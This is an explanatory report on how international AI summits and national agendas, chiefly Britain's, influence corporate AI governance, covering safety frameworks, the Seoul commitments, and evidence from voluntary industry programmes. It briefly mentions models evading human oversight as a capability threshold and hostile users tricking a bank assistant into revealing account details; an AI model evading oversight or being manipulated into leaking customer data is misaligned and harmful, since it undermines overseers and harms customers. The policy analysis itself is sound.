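# How international AI summits and national government agendas shape corporate AI governance practice

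## What are AI summits and national AI agendas, and what is corporate AI governance?

AI summits are government-hosted meetings at which political leaders, officials, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and has continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Over the same period, many governments have set out national AI agendas, which consist of a government's stated aims for AI and the strategies, orders, public bodies and budgets it uses to pursue them.

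Corporate AI governance is the set of rules, roles, tests and records by which a company decides what AI it builds or uses, and how. A declaration that ministers sign at a summit does not change these on its own. It affects a company only when someone there acts on it, for example by writing a policy, running a test or delaying a product.

### The summits, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The United Kingdom hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The talks centred on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the main document, the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union.

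South Korea and the UK co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and widened the theme to safety, innovation and inclusivity. The resulting texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and a day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither. The leaders also took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories later rose from 16 companies to 20.

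France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its main document, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dealt mostly with access to AI, work, energy and the public interest. It lists 58 countries as signatories, though Estonia appears twice. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

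India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organized it around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, science and energy efficiency. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it. The declaration was nonbinding, and Fortune judged the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

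Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The United Arab Emirates will co-chair that summit and host the next one in 2028, according to *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM. Only the first summit had "safety" in its name.

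### What governments agreed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm, whose abilities match or exceed those of the day's most advanced models. The models this definition covers change as the technology advances, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it by 2026. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

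They then made fairly modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies to address them, which could differ with national circumstances. These policies would include tools for safety testing, more expertise in the public sector and more openness from companies developing frontier AI. The commitments also included supporting an international research network and meeting again in 2024.

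The declaration did not bind companies, and only governments and the EU endorsed it. They wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they encouraged everyone involved to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The text contains no duty to report, no inspections and no penalties.

Companies made voluntary commitments at Bletchley, separate from the declaration. At the top of the chair's summary, the UK government announced an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before their release. The fuller account later in the summary describes a weaker commitment. The companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but the text does not specify who tests, when, or what happens after a bad result. Seven companies had also voluntarily published safety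 policies a few days earlier, with encouragement from British officials.

### What a national AI agenda consists of: the British example

Britain's wish to lead on AI governance is older than the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) finds it in the 2017 Industrial Strategy, in which Theresa May's government promised that the country would lead the world in the safe and ethical use of data and AI. The next year, a House of Lords committee was more cautious. Investment in British AI was small compared with that of the United States and China, and the committee wanted the country to find a realistic role, such as bringing other countries together. It suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019, four years before Britain hosted one.

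The UK's National AI Strategy of 2021 set out a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower" while governing the technology well. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government took a restrained approach to rules, asking existing authorities to regulate the use of AI in their own fields and to leave the technology itself alone. Much of the work therefore fell to sector regulators, which each supervise one industry, such as banking or medicines.

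Soon after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, Rishi Sunak's government put money and institutions behind the older ambition. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said in June 2023 that he wanted to make the UK the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. His government had £100 million for an expert taskforce and £900 million for computing power, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. The summit was part of the same programme. A week before it opened, in October, Sunak (2023) used *Prime Minister's speech on AI* to announce the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. It was the first testing institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He also ruled out a rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet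 fully understand.

By November 2023, the British AI agenda included a goal, several budgets, a new public body and a diplomatic event, but the government had chosen not to legislate. The law firm Cooley noted in *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the King's Speech of 7 November, which sets out the government's planned legislation, did not mention an AI bill. The government hoped to make the UK the home of AI safety regulation, but it had no regulation aimed at frontier models and depended on the companies' goodwill for access to those models before release.

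Agendas also change when governments change. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap with legislation but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. Its best-known AI document from that period, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, was about growth and adoption.

### Why governments want to host

Countries host summits partly to gain influence. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK lacks the United States' direct hold over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A host without those advantages can still choose the summit's subject and guests. Sunak chose frontier risk, and he invited China knowing that some would object. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) gives a similar reason, which is that hosting would let the country help shape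 the debate on international governance and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights.

Investment matters at least as much. Sunak argued that a global leader in safe AI would attract more of the new jobs and money. The UK government's press release announcing the summit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices and that the data company Palantir would make Britain its European base for AI development. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the Geneva summit, was blunter. He said the government wanted above all to show off the country's appeal to AI companies, and secondly to advance international cooperation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. In 2025 the Swiss government had assumed that the summit would add nothing to public spending,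 but it has since put six million francs into it.

Hosts also hope to improve their reputations. A week after Bletchley, the British technology minister Paul Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that the event had "firmly established" the UK as a global leader on AI safety. The Emirati news agency WAM presented the UAE's two turns as co-chair and host as a sign of growing international trust more than a year before the first of them. Statements like these are good evidence of what hosts hoped to gain, but don't reliably show that they gained it. Hosts' aims can also conflict, since a government trying to attract AI companies has a reason not to press them too hard.

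### What corporate AI governance looks like

A bank that wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about loans probably already has a written policy on which AI tools staff may use and what customer data they may enter. The policy makes a named executive, perhaps the chief risk officer, responsible for the project. Before the bank buys anything, a small group from the legal, security and business teams reviews the risks by asking what the assistant might get wrong, who would be harmed and which laws apply. Staff then test whether the assistant invents interest rates, whether it treats some customers worse than others and whether a hostile user can trick it into revealing account details.

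Someone must then decide whether to release the assistant, and a well-run bank records who decided, on what evidence and under what conditions. The board of directors should receive regular reports and be able to question management about them, though it does not approve every chatbot. When the assistant misleads a customer, staff write an incident report, fix the fault and, where the rules require it, inform the regulator. Many companies have only some of these parts, and a policy has no effect if nobody consults it.

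The bank in this example is a deployer, a company or public body that uses AI models made by others in its own work or products. A developer is a company that trains AI models. Many firms are both. Microsoft, for instance, trains its own models and also sells products that run on OpenAI's.

Developers have the same kinds of policies, reviews and sign-offs, but apply them to the model itself, which millions of people may use for purposes nobody planned. Leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test for severe risks, what they do when they find them and who decides. The framework usually contains capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The ministers in Seoul had two such abilities in mind: evading human oversight, and giving meaningful help to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Developers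 normally publish a model card with each new model, which describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. They may also agree to pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body such as a testing institute examines the model before release.

Developers and deployers depend on each other because a bank that deploys a model cannot inspect how the developer trained it, while the developer cannot foresee every use that a bank or hospital will find for it. Participants at Bletchley discussed this problem, and the UK government recorded the view that safety testing should also cover deployment, since some risks arise only from the setting. One suggestion was that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Even so, governments at the early summits addressed mainly frontier developers. The Seoul ministers' statement uses the phrase "AI developers and deployers" in a passage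 about energy and resource use.

### Promises, standards and law

A company may run the same safety test for different reasons. One is that it has made a voluntary commitment, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which is a public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own. A signatory that breaks these commitments risks embarrassment and the distrust of officials, and perhaps legal trouble under another rule, for example one against misleading customers.

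A company may instead be following a formal standard, a technical document that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization writes by consensus. Companies can usually choose whether to adopt a standard, but they have less choice once a large customer requires compliance in a contract or a regulator treats the standard as good practice. A law binds every company within its scope. Authorities can fine companies that break the EU's AI Act, for example, which was still a draft when the Bletchley summit met.

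Practices can move from one category to another through codification, which means writing a voluntary practice into law, an official code or a formal standard. At Bletchley, several participants said that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Some suggested that governments might in certain cases presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. According to Cooley, Sunak acknowledged at the summit that binding requirements would "likely be necessary" one day, but he wanted enough testing first to give lawmakers evidence.

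## How can a government's agenda change what a company does?

A government that has decided not to legislate can still change what companies do. It can publicly ask them to change, get them to sign promises, publish examples of good practice, test their products, threaten them with a law, inspect them through existing regulators or refuse to buy from them. Most research on these methods is older than AI governance and comes from areas such as pollution, labour rights and public health.

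Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, estimate that there are perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the United States and more than 300 in the EU. They find that firms join mainly to avoid the cost of regulation, to please customers and other outsiders, and because of their managers' own values. A programme's effect depends on how many firms join and how much each one changes as a result. A promise that every company signs can therefore achieve very little if it commits them only to what they already do.

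*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) uses the term "orchestration" for the way governments support and steer rules that companies and campaign groups run themselves. In facilitative orchestration, a government brings the parties together, pays some of the costs and praises good schemes. In directive orchestration, it uses its own powers, such as ordering companies to disclose information or attaching conditions to public contracts. Abbott and Snidal consider facilitation the more important form internationally, because a state has limited power over what companies do abroad. An AI summit is mostly facilitative, but a national agenda can include both forms.

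### Requests, promises and lists of good practices

A government can change what a company does most quickly by making a public request with a deadline. A minister names the companies, asks each for a specific document and sets a date, preferably just before an event their executives want to attend. The staff who deal with governments take the request to senior managers, who decide what to publish. Officials and journalists can then point out which companies have not replied. This works best with a few well-known companies that care about their standing with the government, such as the seven that published safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

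A government's request can fail even when no company refuses it. A company may submit a document it had already written, or a thin one written for the occasion, and officials may not ask again after the event. The terms can also be too lenient. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency encouraged firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, but it measured those cuts from 1988, so firms could count reductions they had made before the agency asked for any.

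A government can influence a company by getting it to sign a promise. Officials and the company agree on the wording, an executive signs it, and researchers, reporters or the company's own employees can later compare it with what the company does. If the comparison embarrasses the company, managers have a reason to close the gap. This only works if those people can tell whether the company has kept its word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticize promises from 2023 for vague wording and the lack of any system for monitoring them. They recommend that each promise state its goal and what would count as evidence of success, suit the signatory's role in the AI industry, and be publicly verifiable.

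England's Public Health Responsibility Deal was a set of voluntary pledges that ran from 2011 to 2015. In one of them, alcohol companies promised that by December 2013 over 80% of products on the shelf would carry labels with the alcohol content, official drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy. Anyone could have checked this in a shop, but six health bodies still refused to sign up to the agreement, according to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*. They objected to the industry's conflicts of interest and to weak policies, and said it was unclear what would happen to companies that failed to deliver.

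Companies may also choose promises that are easy to keep. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 places in the deal's main group, and signatories preferred informing consumers to measures such as restricting their own marketing. The review *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* found that most of the pledges they chose were likely to have limited impact on health. Even a promise with an exact number can be weak if it is collective. In an American scheme described in *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, 16 food manufacturers promised that together they would sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories by 2015 than in 2007. If the total was too high, a critic could not say which company had broken the promise.

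An official list of good practices can influence companies that have not signed any commitments. Officials publish what the more careful companies already do, and staff at other companies use the list as a template because it saves them from inventing a policy. Insurers and large customers may start asking about the same practices. The list needs to be specific enough to follow, and companies are more likely to follow it properly if they benefit, for example by having fewer accidents. Otherwise they may copy the headings without changing what they do.

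Companies can choose the least demanding of several competing lists, but competition does not always lower standards. Abbott and Snidal report that the forestry industry tightened some rules in its own certification schemes to compete with the independent Forest Stewardship Council, while the council relaxed some of its rules to accommodate business.

### Access, supervision and purchasing

Government access to models changes what a company does when testers find problems. During pre-deployment testing, staff at a testing institute try to make the model do something dangerous, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they report or delays the launch. If this happens with every major model, the developer's engineers begin to schedule time for it. For this to work, the institute needs enough time with the model and staff with expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biological weapons.

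This route fails when the institute receives the model too late for anyone to act on the results, or when the developer is free to ignore them. An institute that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to be tactful, since a company it has embarrassed may not grant access again.

Sector regulators already have legal power over the firms they supervise. Once a government asks them to look at AI as part of its national agenda, as Britain's did in 2022, they tell banks or hospitals what they expect, and inspectors add questions about AI to their normal visits. The firm's compliance staff then write policies and keep records so that they can answer. If inspectors don't understand AI well enough to recognize a poor answer, the firm will learn only how to complete the paperwork. This supervision also doesn't cover companies outside regulated sectors, such as a developer that only trains models.

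A government can also influence companies as a customer. When it writes a requirement into a call for bids, companies that want the contract change their practices, and some extend the change to all their customers because that is simpler. The incentive can be large: according to figures that Abbott and Snidal cite, purchases by public authorities in Europe equalled about 16% of the EU's GDP in the early 2000s. Purchasing law generally bars officials from insisting on a certificate from one particular private scheme, but they can base their requirements on that scheme's standards and accept its certificate as one form of proof.

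Government purchasing has little effect on a company if the government is a minor customer or if the company can make a separate version for public buyers. Officials also have little leverage when only one or two companies can supply what they need, which is a realistic problem with frontier AI.

### The threat of law, codification and liability

Political scientists call the threat of law the "shadow of hierarchy". A government warns an industry that it will legislate unless companies deal with a problem themselves. The companies expect their own rules to be cheaper or more flexible, so they adopt some in the hope that the government will hold off. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a study of environmental policy at the European level, Héritier and Eckert (2008) found that the threat of legislation makes industry willing to regulate itself. Coglianese and Nash describe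 a theoretical model in which companies do more voluntarily as the threat grows, although the public may end up less protected than it would have been by a law.

The threat of regulation has to be credible, which means the government needs the votes to pass a law and the legal reach to enforce it. A threat from one country is weaker against a company based in another. Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate weakened Britain's threat in 2023, although the same companies could see the EU's AI Act coming. Companies that stop believing the threat have less reason to keep up their voluntary work, and even those that believe it may do just enough to make a law look unnecessary.

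Once officials have seen that a voluntary practice is workable, lawmakers can require it of the companies that held back. Early adopters may support this because their competitors will then have the same costs. The requirement is useful only if the practice is clear enough for an inspector to check. Lawmakers can also act too early and require a testing method that is about to become outdated, or they can require only the weakest version of a practice, which every company already follows.

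A company that breaks a public promise may be sued for misleading people, even if the promise was never written into law. Abbott and Snidal give the example of Nike, which made public statements about working conditions in the foreign factories that made its goods. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over those statements to proceed under rules against unfair and deceptive practices. Nike settled the next year and agreed to donate $1.5 million to the FLA, a labour rights scheme.

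After a case like that, a company's lawyers are likely to compare its public statements with its conduct. The company may then improve its conduct, or it may change "we test every model" to "we aim to test our models", which is much harder to prove false. Liability can therefore discourage companies from using the precise wording that makes a promise useful to outsiders.

### What happened in the chemical industry

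Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry began in 1989, may be the most useful precedent for the AI companies' promises. A few bad accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation, above all the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to join the programme.

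Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to have in place but not how much pollution they had to cut. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

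King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. Large American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A facility's score was its actual emissions minus the prediction, so a positive score meant it was dirtier than similar facilities.

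King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to join the programme if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than others in their sector. In a simpler comparison, members cut emissions more slowly than non-members after joining, by a small but statistically significant amount. The difference was no longer significant under a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time. But most members had joined at the start, so that method could draw only on the few firms that joined late or left early. The evidence that the programme did harm is therefore weak, but there was no sign that it helped members cut emissions faster than other firms.

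The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half during the period, but King and Lenox found that non-members sped up their reductions after the programme began, while members hardly did. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. They also note that their models explain only a small part of the differences in improvement, and that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

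King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear power industry, where a strong government regulator backed the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful, though it also dealt with fewer companies, which competed less with one another. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside an industry who know enough to judge its companies. An AI testing institute could be well informed and independent, but it would still need someone able to impose a penalty.

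### Later evidence on voluntary programmes

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study of the same programme, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms having chosen to join. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members, a worse result than King and Lenox found.

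The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that taking part in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

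One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary programme may help companies do what is already in their interest but do less to prevent harm to others. If the same is true of AI, promises should do more to prevent chatbots from leaking customers' data, which loses the company business, than to prevent rare disasters whose victims would mostly have no connection to the company.

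A common proposal for strengthening such programmes is to add outside checks. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article summarizing King's research, lists what effective programmes tend to have: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial (often third-party) compliance checks, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. But in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that the change had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Audits may not achieve much if companies that do badly in them face no serious consequences.

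Researchers still disagree about how well voluntary programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found them quite effective at reducing pollution, others that found no effect and a few that found harm. Coglianese and Nash conclude that any benefits are small, and that programmes work best when the government verifies what companies claim and could plausibly regulate them. Their conclusion seems the safest starting assumption for AI companies' promises too, although the AI industry has far fewer leading companies than the chemical industry, and they are much easier to watch.

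### How to tell influence from coincidence

A company that adopts a policy after a summit might have adopted it anyway. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) examined how likely it was that the exercise pledges in England's Responsibility Deal had led organizations to do things they would not otherwise have done. Four tests help to answer the same question about AI companies.

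A government's request can only have prompted a company's policy if the company adopted the policy after learning that the request was coming. This may be months before the public announcement, since officials often talk to companies in advance. The timing proves little on its own, because in AI a new product, a scandal and a draft law may all arrive within the same few weeks, and any of them could have prompted the policy.

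If a government asks companies to cover nine topics and a company publishes a document with those nine headings, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A general statement that safety matters is much weaker evidence of government influence, because the company could have written it at any time. Influence can also run the other way, since officials often base their requests on what leading companies already do. Comparing the new document with the company's older ones helps show what the company added.

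**Did firms that were not asked change too?** This test needs a comparison group, and a poorly chosen one can easily mislead. In a hypothetical case, a government invites 40 AI developers to promise to publish a safety report with every major model, and 20 of them sign.

| | Published reports before the request | Published reports a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) | +30 points |
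| 20 non-signatories | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) | +20 points |

The share of signatories that publish reports rose by 30 percentage points after they signed, to 80%, while the share of non-signatories rose by 20 points, to 30%. The difference between those increases is 10 points, or two companies out of twenty. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the promise, the signatories would have improved as much as the non-signatories did. A minister might instead cite the current gap of 50 points between the two groups, but 40 points of that gap existed before anyone signed.

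Even those two companies may not be evidence of influence. Six of the ten signatories that had not been publishing reports started, compared with four of the 18 non-signatories that had not been publishing. But companies with safety teams may have been more likely both to sign and to publish. If nine of those ten signatories and only six of the 18 non-signatories already had a safety team before the request, and every company that started publishing had one, then two-thirds of the companies with teams started in each group (six of nine signatories and four of six non-signatories). In that case, signing would have made no difference.

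This problem is called self-selection, and RFF's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* calls it a major difficulty in evaluating any voluntary programme. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues, partly because of self-selection, that people have tended to overstate how well such programmes work. Self-selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry, so a simple comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would have made the programme appear to cause pollution.

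Correcting for self-selection can also introduce errors. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the usual statistical methods may remove part of what makes a programme effective. In the invented case, if some companies set up their safety teams because they knew the request was coming, the calculation would hide a real effect. The four non-signatories might also have started publishing because customers had seen the signatories' reports and asked for the same, in which case subtracting their improvement would remove some of the request's influence.

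A company can publish a policy for a summit and quietly drop it a year later, when the government has changed or officials have lost interest. If the company follows the policy even when that disrupts its plans, for example by delaying a launch because a test went badly a week before, the policy has become part of how it makes decisions. The government may not be the cause, though, because the company might have adopted the practice anyway. A short-lived change may still reflect government influence, since the company may have kept its promise only while it felt the pressure.

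## What did companies publish because the Bletchley and Seoul summits asked?

Governments have twice used a summit as a deadline for AI companies to publish documents about safety. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit, and they did so in late October. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

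### The British request of autumn 2023

Donelan asked about nine areas of safety. The first, which officials called "responsible capability scaling", concerned what a developer would do as its models became more powerful. The others were testing models for dangers, sharing information about them, protecting them from theft, receiving reports of flaws from outsiders, labelling AI-generated material, researching risks, preventing misuse and checking training data. The companies published their answers on 27 October, alongside the UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

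On the same day, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed 42 practices covering the nine areas. The practices on capability scaling were the most demanding. A developer would assess a model's risks before building or releasing it, decide in advance how much risk was too much, and commit to specific safeguards at each level of risk. It would also prepare to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Officials wanted the tests to be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. They also suggested setting a lower "buffer" threshold, so that developers would act before a model reached the dangerous one.

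The government described the list as a potential menu for a very small number of companies and said it was not mandating any combination of policies. Six of the nine areas on the list matched promises that many leading companies had already made to the White House in July 2023, and officials acknowledged that some developers were already following some of the practices.

The government's pages give different counts of the companies that answered. The press release names six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A companion page, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), links to seven policies, including one from the start-up Inflection. Inflection was "a late addition to the list", according to a footnote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both counts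 were therefore right when officials wrote them.

Microsoft, for example, described its internal governance, testing, cybersecurity and controls on data, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. The company also described a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI to review frontier models before release, and supported a coordinated global licensing regime for such models.

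### How the answers compared with the government's list

Fifteen researchers in a group led from Cambridge quickly compared the six original answers with the 42 practices. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might have met and none for a practice it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

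| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling: policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling: referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling: policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Securing models and preventing misuse |

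Meta scored slightly less than 50%, the score a company would have received for earning a "maybe" on every practice. Its low score partly reflects a disagreement about openness. Meta releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. This means it can't keep the weights secret and has much less control over misuse.

Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from any developer. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities and applying stricter safeguards as those abilities grew, which is very close to what the British government described a month later.

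Every company met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that officials had worded it too vaguely. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data, or of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst-case misuse scenario. None did especially well on sharing information with governments.

The scores measure how well the companies' answers matched the list, not how safely the companies behaved. Nate Soares, who wrote most of MIRI's commentary, thought most of the government's requests were reasonable but lacked independent risk assessments. He judged none of the companies' policies close to adequate. Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same commentary, found little in them to evaluate. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who found security flaws and another offered $20,000, while others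 gave no figure but might have paid more. Still, Soares, Gray and the Cambridge-led group all ranked Amazon fifth and Meta last, so the answers at least let outsiders compare companies within days.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit asked companies for much more. Its text has eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The first five deal with managing risk, the sixth with accountability and the last two with transparency.

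In their first commitment, signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to consider how people might foreseeably use or misuse a model, how well its safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of testing by outside evaluators and governments.

The second paragraph requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to crossing a threshold. It may define thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one.

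Under the third paragraph, companies describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights. In the fourth, the most serious, they promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy it at all. The fifth commits them to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

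The sixth paragraph requires companies to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work. Under the seventh, they publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share more with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Under the eighth, they are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance.

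These promises leave the company to choose the threshold, test the model and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that sets a very high threshold could keep its promise for years without changing any release. One that involves no outsiders could satisfy the eighth paragraph by saying so. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

The commitments were nevertheless easier to check than most promises of this kind, because they called for a specific document by a specific date. By contrast, 14 companies made the Seoul AI Business Pledge on the summit's second day. According to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*, they promised to "minimise risks" and to use AI to help vulnerable people, but gave no details of how they would provide that help. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had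 broken this pledge.

### Who signed and who published

The first 16 signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page gives the same date for the additions.

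METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which of the 20 companies have published a framework. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* reproduces a later METR list that gives exact dates for several of the frameworks. The references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give the years for Naver's and Amazon's.

| Company | Signed | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|
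| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 (as Google) | May 2024 |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 |
| Meta | May 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | 2025, probably around the Paris deadline |
| G42 | May 2024 | Probably around the Paris deadline |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft, probably around the Paris deadline; final version later |
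| Cohere | May 2024 | By spring 2025 |
| Magic | February 2025 | By spring 2025 |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | By December 2025 |
| IBM | May 2024 | None; summarized its existing AI governance |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | None for severe risks; published a framework for AI on devices |
| Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None on METR's list |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | February 2025 | None on METR's list |

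Ten of the original 16 signatories published a framework, as did two of the four companies that signed later. Many waited until shortly before the deadline. Meta published a week before the Paris summit opened and Microsoft two days before. A METR index entry dated 8 February 2025 also names Amazon, G42 and xAI. Someone may have added names later, but the entry suggests that about five companies published their first frameworks within days of the deadline. Google DeepMind released a second version of its framework that month.

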